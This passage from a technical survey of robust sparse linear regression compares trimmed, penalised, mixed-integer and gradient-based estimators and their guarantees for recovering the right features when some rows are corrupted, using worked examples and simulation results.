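To resist bad leverage points, a loss has to let a row's pull fall to zero when the row fits badly. Least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, does this by counting only the h smallest squared residuals. Alfons and colleagues added the lasso penalty. Their estimator, sparse least trimmed squares (sparse LTS), minimises

Σ (the h smallest squared residuals) + hλ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

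This amounts to finding the h rows whose lasso fit has the lowest penalised misfit. With h = n it is the ordinary lasso. Trying every set of h rows is impossible in all but tiny tables, so the algorithm improves a set step by step:

1. Draw three rows at random and fit a lasso to them. Compute the residuals of all n rows from this fit and keep the h rows with the smallest squares.
2. Fit a lasso to those h rows, compute all n residuals again, and keep the h smallest. This is a concentration step.
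3. Repeat from 500 random starts with two concentration steps each. Continue the ten most promising until their sets of rows stop changing, and choose the one with the lowest objective.

A concentration step cannot raise the objective. It first keeps the coefficients fixed and selects the h rows they fit best, which cannot raise the sum of squares. It then refits the lasso on those rows, which cannot raise the penalised total. Because there are finitely many sets of h rows, the process must stop, though perhaps at a local minimum.

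In the eight-row table with the single response of −14, suppose h = 7 and the fit starts from the lasso's wrong answer, (0, 1.5). The altered row has a residual of −12.5 and the other residuals are at most 3.5 in size, so the step drops the altered row. The objective is then 48.25. Refitting on the seven remaining rows gives (1.5, 0) and lowers the objective to 12.25. The altered row's residual is now −15.5, so it stays out.

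The leverage point at (+1, −100) shows why the algorithm needs many starts. If the search starts with coefficients (0, 2), the bad row has a residual of zero, so the concentration step drops a good row. The search then gets stuck with a coefficient near 2 on x₂ and an objective of about 43. A search that starts near (1.5, 0) drops the bad row and reaches an objective of 12.25. The algorithm keeps this second fit because its objective is lower.

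A smaller starting set is more likely to contain only good rows. If a quarter of the rows are bad, three random rows are all good about 42% of the time, and a lasso can be fitted to three rows however many features there are. The algorithm for ordinary least trimmed squares starts from as many rows as there are features, so with 50 features, the starting rows would all be good less than once in a million draws.

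The algorithm also centres and scales the features separately within each set of h rows, because averages from the whole table would let the bad rows influence the fit.

Concentration steps are slow because each one requires a complete lasso fit. Yagishita (2024), in *Fast algorithm for sparse least trimmed squares via trimmed-regularized reformulation*, rewrites the problem with an outlier term for each row, much like the mean-shift model, and updates the coefficients and outlier terms together in one loop. The method provably converges to a local minimum of the rewritten problem, which may not be the global one.

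### Guessing the number of bad rows

The breakdown point of sparse LTS is (n − h + 1)/n. Alfons and colleagues recommend keeping about 75% of the rows, which gives a breakdown point of about 25% regardless of the number of features.

Choosing h too large leaves bad rows in the fit. Suppose both rows at (+1, −1) now have a response of −6, instead of one having −14. The sums that determine the lasso fit are unchanged, so the lasso again gives (0, 1.5). With h = 7, a concentration step drops one of the two bad rows, and the fit moves to about (0.23, 0.90). The same two rows still fit worst, and the next step can again drop only one, so the search stalls. More starts would not help, because no other set of seven rows has a lower objective. With h = 6, the first step drops both bad rows and restores the fit to (1.5, 0). The default 75% rule gives h = 6 for eight rows, so it would have worked here.

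If h is too small, the fit discards good rows, which may be the ones that distinguish two features. With h = 4 in the same table, the four rows that the coefficients (0, 1.5) fit best are those where x₁ and x₂ are equal. On those rows, (0, 1.5) and (1.5, 0) make the same predictions, so both have an objective of 7 and the algorithm can't determine which is right. The tie occurs even if all eight responses are correct.

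Alfons and colleagues add a reweighting step to reduce the harm from trimming too many rows. After the trimmed fit, they estimate the noise level from the kept rows and flag any row whose centred residual is more than about 2.24 times that level. In clean data with Gaussian noise, this flags about 2.5% of rows. They then fit a final lasso to all unflagged rows, so good rows that were trimmed can return. The step depends on the trimmed fit being roughly right, so it cannot correct for an h that was too large.

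The analyst must also choose λ without letting the bad rows influence the choice. Alfons and colleagues minimise the Bayes information criterion,

BIC(λ) = log σ̂ + (number of nonzero coefficients) × log(n)/n

where σ̂ is the estimated noise level. The first term rewards a close fit and the second charges for each selected feature. Because σ̂ comes from the rows that the fit kept, a few huge residuals cannot dominate the choice. The alternative is cross-validation with a prediction error that leaves out the largest errors, because the test portions contain bad rows too.

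### A bounded estimate can still select the wrong features

The proof of the lower bound on the breakdown point limits the size of the coefficients but guarantees little about which features are selected. Suppose at most n − h rows are bad, so at least h good rows remain, and let M be the largest absolute response among the good rows. Setting every coefficient to zero gives an objective of at most hM². The minimiser's objective is no larger, so its penalty hλ Σ|βⱼ| is also at most hM², and the absolute coefficients sum to at most M²/λ whatever the bad rows contain.

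In the eight-row table, M = 2 and λ = 1, so the bound is 4. Both the right answer, (1.5, 0), and the wrong one, (0, 1.5), satisfy it easily.

The problem is even clearer for the MM-lasso, which adds the lasso penalty to an MM-estimator (Smucler and Yohai, 2015, *Robust and sparse estimators for linear regression models*). An MM-estimator starts with a highly robust fit, uses it to estimate the noise level, and then refits with a loss that is constant for large residuals. On clean data, the refit is nearly as precise as least squares. If each row's loss is at most 1, the zero fit has a total loss of at most n, so the absolute coefficients of the minimiser sum to at most n/λ for any data. The MM-lasso's breakdown point is therefore at least 1 − 1/n, which would seem to mean that nearly every row could be corrupt. Smucler and Yohai concede that one could call such results "rather vacuous".

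The same reasoning answers the objection in *Robust penalized least squares of depth trimmed residuals regression for high-dimensional data* (2023) that Alfons and colleagues never explained how a breakdown point could exceed 50%. The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero, so they can remain bounded even when most of the data are contaminated.

These bounds also assume a fixed λ. Smucler and Yohai warn that if the analyst chooses λ from the data, the breakdown point may be lower, and the result is only as robust as the method used to choose λ.

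### Simulations and the cancer cell lines

The theory does not cover feature selection, so the evidence comes from simulations in which the relevant features are known. The hardest setting that Alfons and colleagues tried had 100 rows and 20,000 features, 10 of them relevant. They corrupted 10% of the rows, either in the responses alone or in the features as well. Besides the lasso, they tested robust least angle regression (RLARS), which adds features one at a time using correlations that resist outliers. The table gives the share of relevant features that each method missed, with its prediction error on clean data in brackets. A model with the true coefficients would have an error of 1.00.

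| Method | No corruption | Bad responses | Bad responses and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0% (1.43) | 49% (5.19) | 83% (5.57) |
| RLARS | 0% (1.54) | 38% (2.53) | 45% (3.34) |
| Sparse LTS, reweighted | 16% (2.88) | 10% (2.49) | 9% (2.57) |

Sparse LTS found about nine of the ten relevant features in both corrupted settings, while the lasso found about two when the features were corrupt. On clean data (first column), sparse LTS missed 16% of the relevant features and had twice the lasso's prediction error, because it left out a quarter of the rows in a small sample.

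The table does not show the irrelevant features that sparse LTS selected. When the features were corrupted, it selected 0.2% of the 19,990 irrelevant features, or about 40. Fewer than one in five of the features it selected were relevant. The method is therefore better at keeping relevant features in a list of candidates than at producing a list that can be trusted without further checking.

The LAD-lasso was too slow for 20,000 features. With 1,000 features, five of them relevant, it missed only 1% of the relevant ones even with leverage points present, because these pulled only weakly in a wrong direction. In a harsher test, the corrupt rows formed a tight cluster that followed a relationship opposed to the true one, and the LAD-lasso's prediction error rose with the strength of the effect. Sparse LTS did best at most strengths, but at one intermediate strength its error jumped above the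 LAD-lasso's. Moderate outliers can be more harmful than extreme ones because extreme ones are easier to identify and trim.

In the cancer panel, the selected features depended heavily on the method. Alfons and colleagues predicted the level of keratin 18, a protein found in carcinomas. The lasso selected 52 genes and reweighted sparse LTS selected 33, but only three genes were on both lists. One of these was KRT8, a plausible choice because its product, keratin 8, normally pairs with keratin 18 in the cell.

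Each method predicted every cell line from a model fitted to the other 58. With the largest quarter of the errors left out, the typical error was 0.72 for sparse LTS, 0.94 for RLARS and 1.06 for the lasso. This comparison somewhat favours sparse LTS, which was designed to fit most rows well and ignore the rest. The comparison also gives no direct evidence about which of the remaining genes matter.

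Sparse LTS flagged 13 of the 59 cell lines as outliers. The initial trimming had left out 14, so reweighting restored only one. Because the count is so close to that limit, a smaller h might have flagged more lines, and refitting at several values of h would have been a useful check. Like the giant stars, the flagged lines may be correct measurements, in which case the 33 genes describe only the majority of the panel.

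### Exact selection of features and rows

Sparse LTS has two weaknesses that more computing power might fix. Its search can stop at a local minimum, and the lasso penalty tends to select irrelevant features. *Simultaneous Feature Selection and Outlier Detection with Optimality Guarantees* (2020) fits the mean-shift model by least squares, replacing both penalties with chosen limits on the number of nonzero βs and the number of nonzero γs. Allowing m nonzero γs is equivalent to trimming m rows.

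This is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the variables are yes-or-no choices. A solver divides the possible choices into branches and calculates a lower bound on the misfit in each. It discards a branch when that bound is higher than the misfit of the best solution found so far. When no branch remains, the best solution found is provably optimal for the chosen limits. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) develops a similar branch-and-bound search for trimmed regression with a ridge penalty, which does not select features.

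In simulations with 150 rows and 200 features, the exact method selected almost no irrelevant features, whereas sparse LTS selected 41% of them. Both found nearly all the relevant ones. The exact method took about 50 times as long on average. With only 50 rows, it missed 11% of the relevant features and sparse LTS missed 8%, so an optimal solution to the fitting problem is not always closer to the truth. All the methods in this comparison were given the correct number of outliers, which analysts rarely know.

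For real data, the study suggests first setting the limit on bad rows above any plausible number, then choosing the number of features, and then lowering the limit until outliers begin to enter the fit. This procedure also applies to other trimming methods and is safer than starting from an optimistic guess.

The study also predicted infants' weight gain from the abundance of bacteria in their mouths and guts. From 74 types of gut bacteria, the exact method selected one and sparse LTS selected nearly all of them, yet the exact method's prediction error was slightly lower. The exact method's result is much easier to interpret, but an earlier analysis of the same data had selected different gut bacteria, from the same broad group and with effects of the same sign. The solver can prove that a set of features is the best fit, but a different set may fit almost as well.

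### Several sparse models instead of one

When many sets of features fit about equally well, selecting one set for a single sparse model is somewhat arbitrary. Christidis and Cohen Freue (2025), in *Robust Multi-Model Subset Selection*, fit several sparse models together and average their coefficients. Each model uses at most t features and only its best h rows, and no feature may appear in more than u models. A small u forces the models to differ, so correlated features can be spread over several models instead of one being selected in place of the others. With a single model, the method reduces to robust best subset selection, which chooses the best t features and h rows.

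Provided that no small group of rows is degenerate, every model has the same breakdown point as sparse LTS, (n − h + 1)/n.

Christidis and Cohen Freue ran simulations with 50 rows and 500 features, corrupting none, 15% or 30% of the rows. They compared six methods on recall (the share of relevant features found) and precision (the share of selected features that were relevant). The multi-model method ranked best on average for recall at every level of corruption, and the single-model version ranked best for precision. The choice between them therefore depends on whether missing a relevant feature or selecting an irrelevant one does more harm. The multi-model method also predicted clean responses best in every setting with 30% corruption. Its candidate values for h were built around the true share of corrupt rows, so results would probably be somewhat worse for an analyst who doesn't know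 that share.

They also predicted the activity of the gene TRIM32 from 500 other genes in mammalian eye tissue, after corrupting a quarter of each training set. Over 50 random splits of the data, the multi-model method selected 14 genes more than half the time, while sparse LTS selected none that often. One gene, AAK1, appeared in 68% of the multi-model fits and 2% of the sparse LTS fits. Some of this consistency arises because an average of ten models can include more genes than a single model, and nobody knows which genes matter. Still, a gene selected under many splits is a better candidate for follow-up than one selected once.

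Sparse LTS failed outright in a test on glass samples with 486 measurements each. It consistently returned a model with no features at all.

### One robust fit reused for many models

The methods so far repeat a robust fit for each candidate model or penalty weight. Fitting one robust model with all the features and reusing its row weights takes much less computation. *Robust Best Subset Selection via Fast Approximate MM-Estimation* (Huang, Muller and Tarr, 2026) does this with a method called Robust COMBSS. The method fits an MM-estimator once and uses it to give each row a weight, which is close to zero for rows that fit badly. It then compares smaller models by weighted least squares, using the same weights for each.

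The method finds good candidates using COMBSS, an existing technique that replaces the yes-or-no choice for each feature with a number between 0 and 1. This turns the search into a smooth optimisation problem. In simulations with 10% of rows corrupted, ordinary COMBSS selected the right features much less often than on clean data, while the robust version was largely unaffected.

The robust version took three times as long as ordinary COMBSS with 20 features and nine times as long with 50. It was still 35 and 120 times as fast, respectively, as an alternative that uses an established robust resampling method. Most of the speedup comes from reusing the weights. In a separate exhaustive comparison of 4,096 models of basketball players' assist rates, reusing the weights took about four seconds, while repeated MM-estimation took about 90 minutes. Both chose the same one-feature model. A standard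 non-robust criterion chose a model with eight features that predicted about equally well, so prediction error could not be used to decide which list of features to trust.

Robust COMBSS works only when there are fewer features than rows, because its initial fit includes every feature. That rules it out for the cancer panel and for most gene-expression data. The initial fit can also fail even with fewer features than rows. Shin and Park's method likewise starts with a single robust fit, then compresses that fit's predictions into a sparse model. They found that the initial fit failed without warning when the number of features was large relative to the number of rows. Screening out most features beforehand fixed this, but the screening step must then resist outliers and keep all the relevant features.

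Removing the influence of bad rows does not guarantee that a short list of features will be enough for accurate predictions. In their experiments on superconducting materials, predictions stayed stable when they shifted some of the training responses, but the compressed model still used about 67 to 69 of the 81 features. Forcing it down to about 13 made it noticeably less accurate.

### Choosing an estimator

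The sizes in the table are those for which the studies reported results, not strict limits, except where the table gives a requirement.

| Estimator | Corruption tolerated | Size of problem | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD-lasso or Huber loss with a lasso penalty | Bad responses in rows with ordinary feature values | LAD-lasso: 1,000 features, but too slow at 20,000 | One bad leverage point can control the fit |
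| Mean-shift model with a hard cut-off | Bad responses, which it can ignore completely | Can have more features than rows | The result depends on the starting point |
| Sparse LTS | Up to n − h bad rows, in features or responses | 22,283 features; slow above about 10,000 | Selects many irrelevant features; fails if h is too large |
| MM-lasso | Bad rows, in features or responses, if the initial fit is sound | Can have more features than rows | Inherits the errors of the initial fit |
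| Mixed-integer selection | Bad rows up to a chosen limit | 200 features and 150 rows | Long computing times; needs good limits on both features and bad rows |
| Robust multi-model selection | Up to n − h bad rows in each model | About 1,300 features | Spreads the answer over several models, so the combined list is longer |
| Robust COMBSS | Bad rows that the initial fit gives little weight | 100 features; requires fewer features than rows | A misled initial fit gives every candidate model the wrong weights |

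## When recovery of the right features is guaranteed

A bound on the coefficient error is weaker than a guarantee of the right support, but it implies one when every relevant feature has a large enough coefficient. Suppose a method's total error is at most δ:

√(Σⱼ (β̂ⱼ − βⱼ)²) ≤ δ

Then no single coefficient is off by more than δ, which gives two inequalities:

- |β̂ⱼ| ≤ δ if feature j is irrelevant (βⱼ = 0)
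- |β̂ⱼ| ≥ |βⱼ| − δ > δ if |βⱼ| > 2δ

If every nonzero coefficient exceeds 2δ, keeping the features whose estimates exceed δ therefore gives exactly the right support.

With δ = 0.3 and true coefficients (2, 1, 0.4, 0), the estimate (2, 1, 0.2, 0.22) has a total error of 0.297. It is within the bound but ranks the irrelevant fourth feature above the relevant third one. If the third coefficient were 0.7, its estimate would be at least 0.4, and a cut-off of 0.3 would separate the two features.

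The condition gets harder to meet as the number of relevant features, k, grows. If their coefficients are equal and √(Σⱼ βⱼ²) = 1, each coefficient is 1/√k, so δ must be below 1/(2√k). This limit is 0.16 for 10 features and 0.05 for 100.

Even on clean data, the lasso needs incoherence as well as strong signals and about k log p rows. Incoherence limits how well the relevant features can approximate an irrelevant one. When any irrelevant feature is regressed on all the relevant ones, the absolute values of the coefficients must sum to less than 1. If an irrelevant gene has a correlation of 0.4 with each of two uncorrelated relevant genes, the sum is 0.8 and the condition holds. If the correlations are 0.6, the sum is 1.2 and the condition fails. Maurya and Honorio found that the lasso's success under attack also depends on incoherence, along with the adversary's budget and the largest and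 smallest eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix.

### Guarantees when only the responses are corrupt

L1 regression uses the same absolute loss as the LAD-lasso. *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression* (Karmalkar and Price, 2019) adds a limit on Σⱼ|βⱼ| and proves that the method tolerates arbitrary corruption of up to about 23.9% of the responses when the features are independent Gaussians.

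The number comes from a short argument, which is simplest when the good rows have no noise. Let v be the difference between a wrong fit's coefficients and the true ones. The true coefficients fit every good row perfectly, so the wrong fit adds |xᵢ'v| to the total absolute error on each good row. On each bad row, it can reduce the error by at most |xᵢ'v|. The wrong fit can therefore match or beat the true coefficients only if the bad rows account for at least half of the sum of |xᵢ'v| over all rows. An adversary would corrupt the rows where |xᵢ'v| is largest. With Gaussian features, xᵢ'v is Gaussian, and the largest 23.9% of the absolute values make up half of their sum.

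The same reasoning applies to the eight-row table. After the responses are flipped in two rows where x₁ and x₂ differ, the coefficients (2, 0) and (0, 2) each miss two rows by 4. Flipping a quarter of the responses is therefore enough for a tie, and flipping one more in such a row makes x₂ the better fit.

The theorem requires a number of rows proportional to k log(p/k), about as many as clean data would require. If the good rows have no noise and the analyst sets the limit on Σⱼ|βⱼ| to its true value, the fit recovers the coefficients and their support exactly. With noise, the error bound is proportional to the average absolute noise and does not shrink as rows accumulate, because the theorem also covers noise chosen by an adversary. Recovering the right features then requires their coefficients to be large compared with the noise. Karmalkar and Price also showed that the 23.9% threshold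 is tight, since the method fails on some datasets above it. On clean data with Gaussian noise, L1 regression needs about 56% more rows than least squares for the same accuracy.

The Huber loss with a lasso penalty has an error bound that improves with more data. *RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026) summarises a 2019 result by Dalalyan and Thompson in which the error is of order √(k/n) + η, up to logarithmic factors, where η is the share of corrupt responses. The result assumes incoherence and an adversary who picks which rows to corrupt without seeing the data, but can then choose the false responses freely.

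With 1,000 rows, 10 relevant features and 5% corruption, √(k/n) + η is 0.15. The bound would then guarantee recovery of features with coefficients above 0.3 times the noise level if the omitted factor were 1, or above 0.9 times if it were 3. Adding rows reduces √(k/n) but not η, so at a constant η the bound never covers features with small enough coefficients.

### Why a convex fit can lose the support

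When features can be corrupted as well, a single corrupted row can make a large class of methods fail to recover the right features. Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013) showed this in *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit* for every method that minimises a convex loss of the residuals subject to a convex limit on the coefficients, provided that the limit treats all features alike. The class includes the lasso, the LAD-lasso and the penalised Huber fit.

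The adversary picks k irrelevant features and constructs a false model that gives them the true coefficients. It then adds one row that the false model fits perfectly, with zeros for the relevant features and huge values for the others. The false model satisfies the same bound as the true one, and its loss on the good rows is finite. Any model that uses only the relevant features predicts zero for the planted row, so its loss grows without limit as the planted values grow. The optimal fit therefore can't have the right support, even though its coefficients stay bounded.

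This theorem covers only convex fits to the raw rows, and it needs feature values that can grow without limit, so it does not apply to the keyword counts capped at 20. Barik and Honorio (2023), in *Outlier-robust Estimation of a Sparse Linear Model Using Invexity*, cite it for the broader claim that no method based on convex optimisation can recover the exact support when there are outliers, but it does not rule out methods that solve one convex problem to weight the rows and another to fit them. Sasai and Fujisawa (2025), in *Outlier Robust and Sparse Estimation of Linear Regression Coefficients*, proved error bounds for contaminated features, and Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi describe an earlier method in that line of work as a Huber lasso with row weights from a convex relaxation. A bound on the coefficient error is enough to recover the support if the signals are strong enough.

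Giving up convexity does not guarantee recovery either. Chen and colleagues examined an exhaustive search that tries every set of n rows and k features, where n is the number of good rows and k is the number of relevant features, and keeps the combination with the smallest squared error. The mixed-integer method for trimmed regression solves essentially this problem. In their example, all k relevant coefficients equal 1 and the noise variance is k. The adversary adds rows in which one irrelevant feature explains the response perfectly. Swapping a relevant feature for this one raises the squared error on a good row from about k to k + 2, a relative increase of 2/k, but the search can then replace some good rows with planted ones that have no error. Once there are more than about 3n/(k + 1) planted rows, the replacement removes more error than the swap adds, and the best fit uses the wrong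 set of features. For 10 relevant features this takes planted rows equal to 27% of the good ones, and for 100 it takes 3%.

### Robust matching pursuit

Chen and colleagues proposed a method that examines one feature at a time. Ordinary matching pursuit selects features by their inner product with the response, Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ. Robust matching pursuit replaces this with a trimmed inner product:

1. For feature j, compute the product xᵢⱼyᵢ in every row.
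2. Discard the n₁ products that are largest in absolute value, where n₁ is an upper limit on the number of bad rows.
3. Add up the rest, and select the k features with the largest absolute sums.

In the eight-row table with one response of −14, the ordinary inner products are 0 for x₁ and 16 for x₂, so the wrong feature ranks first. With n₁ = 1, trimming removes −14 from the first sum and 14 from the second. The sums become 14 and 2, so x₁ ranks first. The result is the same for the leverage point with features (+1, −100) and response −200, because trimming removes its products, −200 and 20,000, first.

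Trimming cannot remove a bad product of ordinary size, but it limits the damage. Any bad product that survives is no larger than some good product that the method discarded. The total distortion is therefore at most 2n₁ times the largest good product. For features with variance 1, that product is of order log p times the typical size of the response. To keep the ranking right, the distortion divided by n must be smaller than the smallest relevant coefficient. If the k coefficients are equal and the noise is no stronger than the signal, this gives a tolerance of order

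n₁ ≲ n / (√k log p)

With n = 1,000 rows and k = 10 relevant features out of p = 20,000, √k is 3.16 and log p is 9.90, so the formula gives 32 bad rows, or 3.2%.

This omits the constants. The proof bounds the largest good values by four standard deviations times √(log n + log p), for the features and again for the response. Restoring these constants reduces the tolerance from 32 rows to about 0.3 of a row, even with no noise. The guarantee would not cover one bad row until the table had roughly 4,000 rows. These are worst-case bounds, and the method can do much better in practice. The formula shows how tolerance changes with k and p, but it does not give a count of permissible bad rows.

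The claim that robust matching pursuit tolerates more outliers than exhaustive search is also true only when √k exceeds log p, because their tolerances are of order n/(√k log p) and n/k, respectively. With p = 20,000 features, k must be at least about 100 relevant features.

Two further conditions limit the method's use on gene data. First, the theorem assumes that the features are independent, with equal variances and light tails (sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a Gaussian). The method scores each feature separately, so an irrelevant gene that is correlated with several relevant ones can get a high score even when no data is corrupted. Second, the proof yields the √k only if the nonzero coefficients are of similar size. If one of the ten is a tenth as large as the others, the amount of corruption the method can tolerate while still recovering all ten features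 falls roughly tenfold.

The analyst needs only upper bounds on n₁ and k. If k is too high, the list contains the true support plus some extra features. The guarantee also covers scattered errors, up to n₁/2 per column, even if every row contains a corrupt entry.

In simulations with 1,600 good rows and 4,000 features, 10 of them relevant, robust matching pursuit found more of the relevant features than the lasso or the penalised Huber fit, especially when there were many outliers. Beyond about 4% outliers, the other two methods returned coefficients close to zero. Rescaling the largest feature values, or dropping the rows with the most of these values, hardly helped the Huber fit. However, the comparison favours robust matching pursuit, because the researchers built the bad rows around the best wrong fit that a lasso-type method could find.

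### Robust gradients with hard thresholding

Robust matching pursuit uses the raw response, so the effects of the other relevant features act as noise when it scores each one. Liu and colleagues avoid this by improving the fit in steps and estimating each step robustly. They start with all coefficients at zero and repeat three operations:

1. Compute each row's gradient, xᵢ(xᵢ'β − yᵢ), which shows how the row would change the current coefficients.
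2. Estimate the mean gradient of the good rows with a method that resists outliers.
3. Move the coefficients against that mean and set all but the k′ largest to zero.

With an ordinary average in the second operation, this is iterative hard thresholding, a standard method for clean data. In the eight-row table with the response of −14, the ordinary average makes the first step select x₂. The altered row has a gradient of (14, −14), while every other gradient has entries of 2 or −2. Leaving out the altered row and keeping one feature gives the coefficients (2, 0) in a single step of size 1. All the good rows then have zero residuals and zero gradients, so the coefficients stop changing.

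When a table has many columns, bad gradients can be detected jointly even if none stands out individually. To shift the mean gradient by s, a fraction η of bad rows must have gradients about s/η away in a common direction, which adds about s²/η to the variance in that direction. If 5% of rows are bad, shifting the mean by 0.5 adds about 5 to a variance that would otherwise be near 1. A filter searches for directions with too much variance and removes rows that contribute to it.

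This argument also suggests why the error depends on what the analyst knows about the features. A shift of √η adds only about 1 to the variance, which is hard to recognise if the clean variance is uncertain. Liu and colleagues prove that the error is of order σ√η, where σ is the noise level, when the covariance matrix is unknown but sparse. If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the analyst can detect smaller increases in variance, and the error falls to order ση, up to logarithmic factors. At 5% corruption, √η is 0.22 and η is 0.05.

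Both bounds allow a fraction of bad rows that does not shrink as k or p grows. Both are proportional to the noise, so recovery is exact without noise. However, they bound the coefficient error, and recovering the support still requires every relevant coefficient to exceed twice the bound. If k equal coefficients together are about as strong as the noise, even the better bound guarantees support recovery only when η is below a multiple of 1/√k. The gain over robust matching pursuit is then mostly the logarithmic factor, but it becomes large when the noise is weak.

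The theory assumes Gaussian features and a sample size that grows with k² log p. When features are correlated, the method may keep k′ features, where k′ is larger than k. If the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is three times the smallest, k′ is 9k. For a true support of 10, that is 90 features, so the analyst must apply a cut-off afterwards.

Later work weakens the assumptions about the features. *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs* (2024) needs only limits on their third and fourth moments and reaches an error of order √η with about k²/η rows, up to logarithms. It handles heavy tails by clipping very large feature values. Because only the relevant features affect the response and they rarely reach the clipping level, clipping damages few good rows, and the method can treat those as additional outliers. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error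 under Huber Contamination* gives efficient methods with an error of order η, without the extra logarithm, against the weaker adversary of Huber's model. For estimating a sparse mean, it uses about k²/η² rows. With k = 10 and η = 0.05, the two row counts are 2,000 and 40,000, before logarithms and constants.

A guarantee that holds when a constant fraction of the data is corrupted can still require that fraction to be small. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) speeds up robust sparse mean estimation, the step that takes most of the computing time here, but its theorem for heavy-tailed data covers at most 1% corruption.

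### The invex formulation

Barik and Honorio aim directly at the support. They give each row a weight bᵢ between 0 and 1, require the weights to add up to at least m, and minimise

Σᵢ bᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ'β)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

This is close to sparse least trimmed squares with h = m. Ideally, m good rows get a weight of 1 and all other rows get 0. The problem is nonconvex because the weights multiply the squared residuals.

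They then replace the list of coefficients with a (p + 1) × (p + 1) matrix that stands in for the coefficients and all their products βⱼβₗ. Each squared residual is a linear function of this matrix, which simplifies the problem. They prove that the new objective is invex, which means that every point with zero gradient is a global minimum.

The theorem assumes sub-Gaussian features, incoherence, and m of at least order k³ log² p. Under these assumptions, with high probability, the solution gives full weight to m good rows and none to the others, and selects no irrelevant feature. If the smallest true coefficient is more than twice the estimation error, it also selects every relevant feature.

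The required sample is large. For 10 relevant features among 20,000, k³ log² p is about 98,000 good rows, compared with 99 for k log p. The matrix would have 400 million entries. Barik and Honorio also know of no general algorithm that is guaranteed to solve invex problems quickly.

Invexity also gives less protection against bad stopping points than its definition suggests, because the weights are constrained and the solution can lie on the boundary, where the gradient is not zero. In the eight-row table with the leverage point at (+1, −100), no penalty and m = 7, one fit keeps the bad row and has an objective of about 22, while dropping that row gives an objective of zero. An algorithm that alternates between improving the weights and the coefficients can stop at the worse fit, because its weights and coefficients are each optimal given the other.

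The theorem also requires every bad row's squared residual at the true coefficients to exceed every good row's by at least some ρ, and the results work well only when ρ is large. This excludes the moderate outliers that caused trouble for sparse least trimmed squares in simulations. Barik and Honorio add that if m or more bad rows follow a different sparse linear model, the solution may describe that model instead.

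### Guarantees for trimmed likelihood

Two 2026 papers by Maurya, Barik and Honorio extend this work. *Robust Estimation of a Sparse Linear Model* develops a non-convex robust version of the lasso designed to identify the support, and allows corruption from heavy-tailed distributions with only a few bounded moments. *Provable Guarantees For Robust Feature Selection in Sparse Linear Models in High-Dimensions* has a broader result, which covers linear and logistic regression when an adversary corrupts both the features and labels of a constant fraction of the rows.

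The method in the second paper maximises a trimmed likelihood with a lasso penalty. The likelihood measures how probable the observed responses are under the model, and trimming counts only the rows whose responses are most probable. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, this reduces to the objective of sparse least trimmed squares. *A General Family of Trimmed Estimators for Robust High-dimensional Data Analysis* (2016) had analysed trimmed sparse regression but left the theory for models such as logistic regression to future work.

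Maurya and colleagues prove that any local optimum of their relaxed problem has an error within logarithmic factors of the best that any method could guarantee. They also prove that the method recovers the true support efficiently, since the number of rows it needs grows only with the logarithm of p. The noise must have a bounded fourth moment, which allows much heavier tails than a Gaussian. A t-distribution qualifies if it has more than four degrees of freedom.

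A guarantee for every local optimum cannot hold for every possible bad row, though it would be valuable because concentration steps can stop at a local optimum that is not the global one. The leverage point at (+1, −100) kept the trimmed fit on the wrong feature, and a planted feature value that is large enough relative to the number of rows can do the same in a table of any size. The theorem must therefore rest on conditions that exclude such fits, such as a limit on feature values. An analyst who relies on it should still screen for extreme feature values and use many starting points.

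Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi report that the method of Maurya and colleagues (2026) has a coefficient error of order √(kη), up to logarithmic factors, where k is the number of relevant features and η is the fraction of corrupted data. With 10 relevant features and 5% corruption, √(kη) is 0.71, about three times the √η of the robust gradient method. The larger error does not by itself make the feature list worse, because it can be possible to prove directly that a method recovers the right features even when this can't be derived from its coefficient error.

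The table compares the main conditions. All sample sizes and tolerances omit constant factors, except the 23.9%.

| Method | Assumed about the good rows | Rows needed | Corruption tolerated | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 regression | Independent Gaussian features | k log(p/k) | 23.9% of responses | Coefficient error |
| Penalised Huber loss | Incoherent features | k, times logarithms | A small share η of responses, which adds η to the error | Coefficient error |
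| Robust matching pursuit | Independent sub-Gaussian features; similar nonzero coefficients | k log p | A fraction 1/(√k log p) of rows | Exact support |
| Robust gradients | Gaussian features; identity or sparse covariance | k² log p | A constant fraction of rows | Coefficient error |
| Invex formulation | Sub-Gaussian, incoherent features | k³ log² p good rows | Rows that fit the truth clearly worse than every good row | Exact support, if coefficients are large enough |
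| Trimmed likelihood | Noise with a bounded fourth moment | Grows with log p | A constant fraction of rows | Exact support |

### What is possible and what is fast

With unlimited computing time, an analyst could tolerate a constant fraction of arbitrary outliers and keep the error to order ση, the best possible rate. The oldest methods that achieve this have running times that grow exponentially with the number of features. Efficient methods now nearly match this error, but those with proven guarantees against corrupt features tend to need more rows.

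The gap is clearest in the change from k log p to k² log p, which arises when the filter looks for a direction with too much variance. Checking every combination of a few features would take too long, so efficient methods solve a relaxed version of the problem, which needs more data to avoid false alarms. For k = 10 relevant features among p = 20,000, the two formulas give 99 and 990 rows. For k = 50, they give about 500 and 25,000.

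Liu and colleagues note that the k² appears to be necessary for estimating a sparse mean efficiently. The evidence is a lower bound for algorithms that use only approximate averages of the data. Many practical methods work this way, but the bound does not rule out a fast algorithm of another kind. It also does not apply directly to methods that recover the support without estimating a sparse mean.

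There is also a gap between slow and fast methods when only the responses are corrupt. The slow estimator by Diakonikolas and colleagues keeps improving as rows are added, while the error bound for the fast Huber method stops improving at order η. Karmalkar and Price left open whether any efficient method could tolerate every corruption rate below 50%.

These distinctions hardly matter for the smallest tables. The cancer panel has 59 rows, and if five genes are relevant, k log p is already 50 and k² log p is 250. Once the constants are included, none of these theorems is likely to apply to the panel, even if every row is clean.

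### Which assumptions an analyst can check

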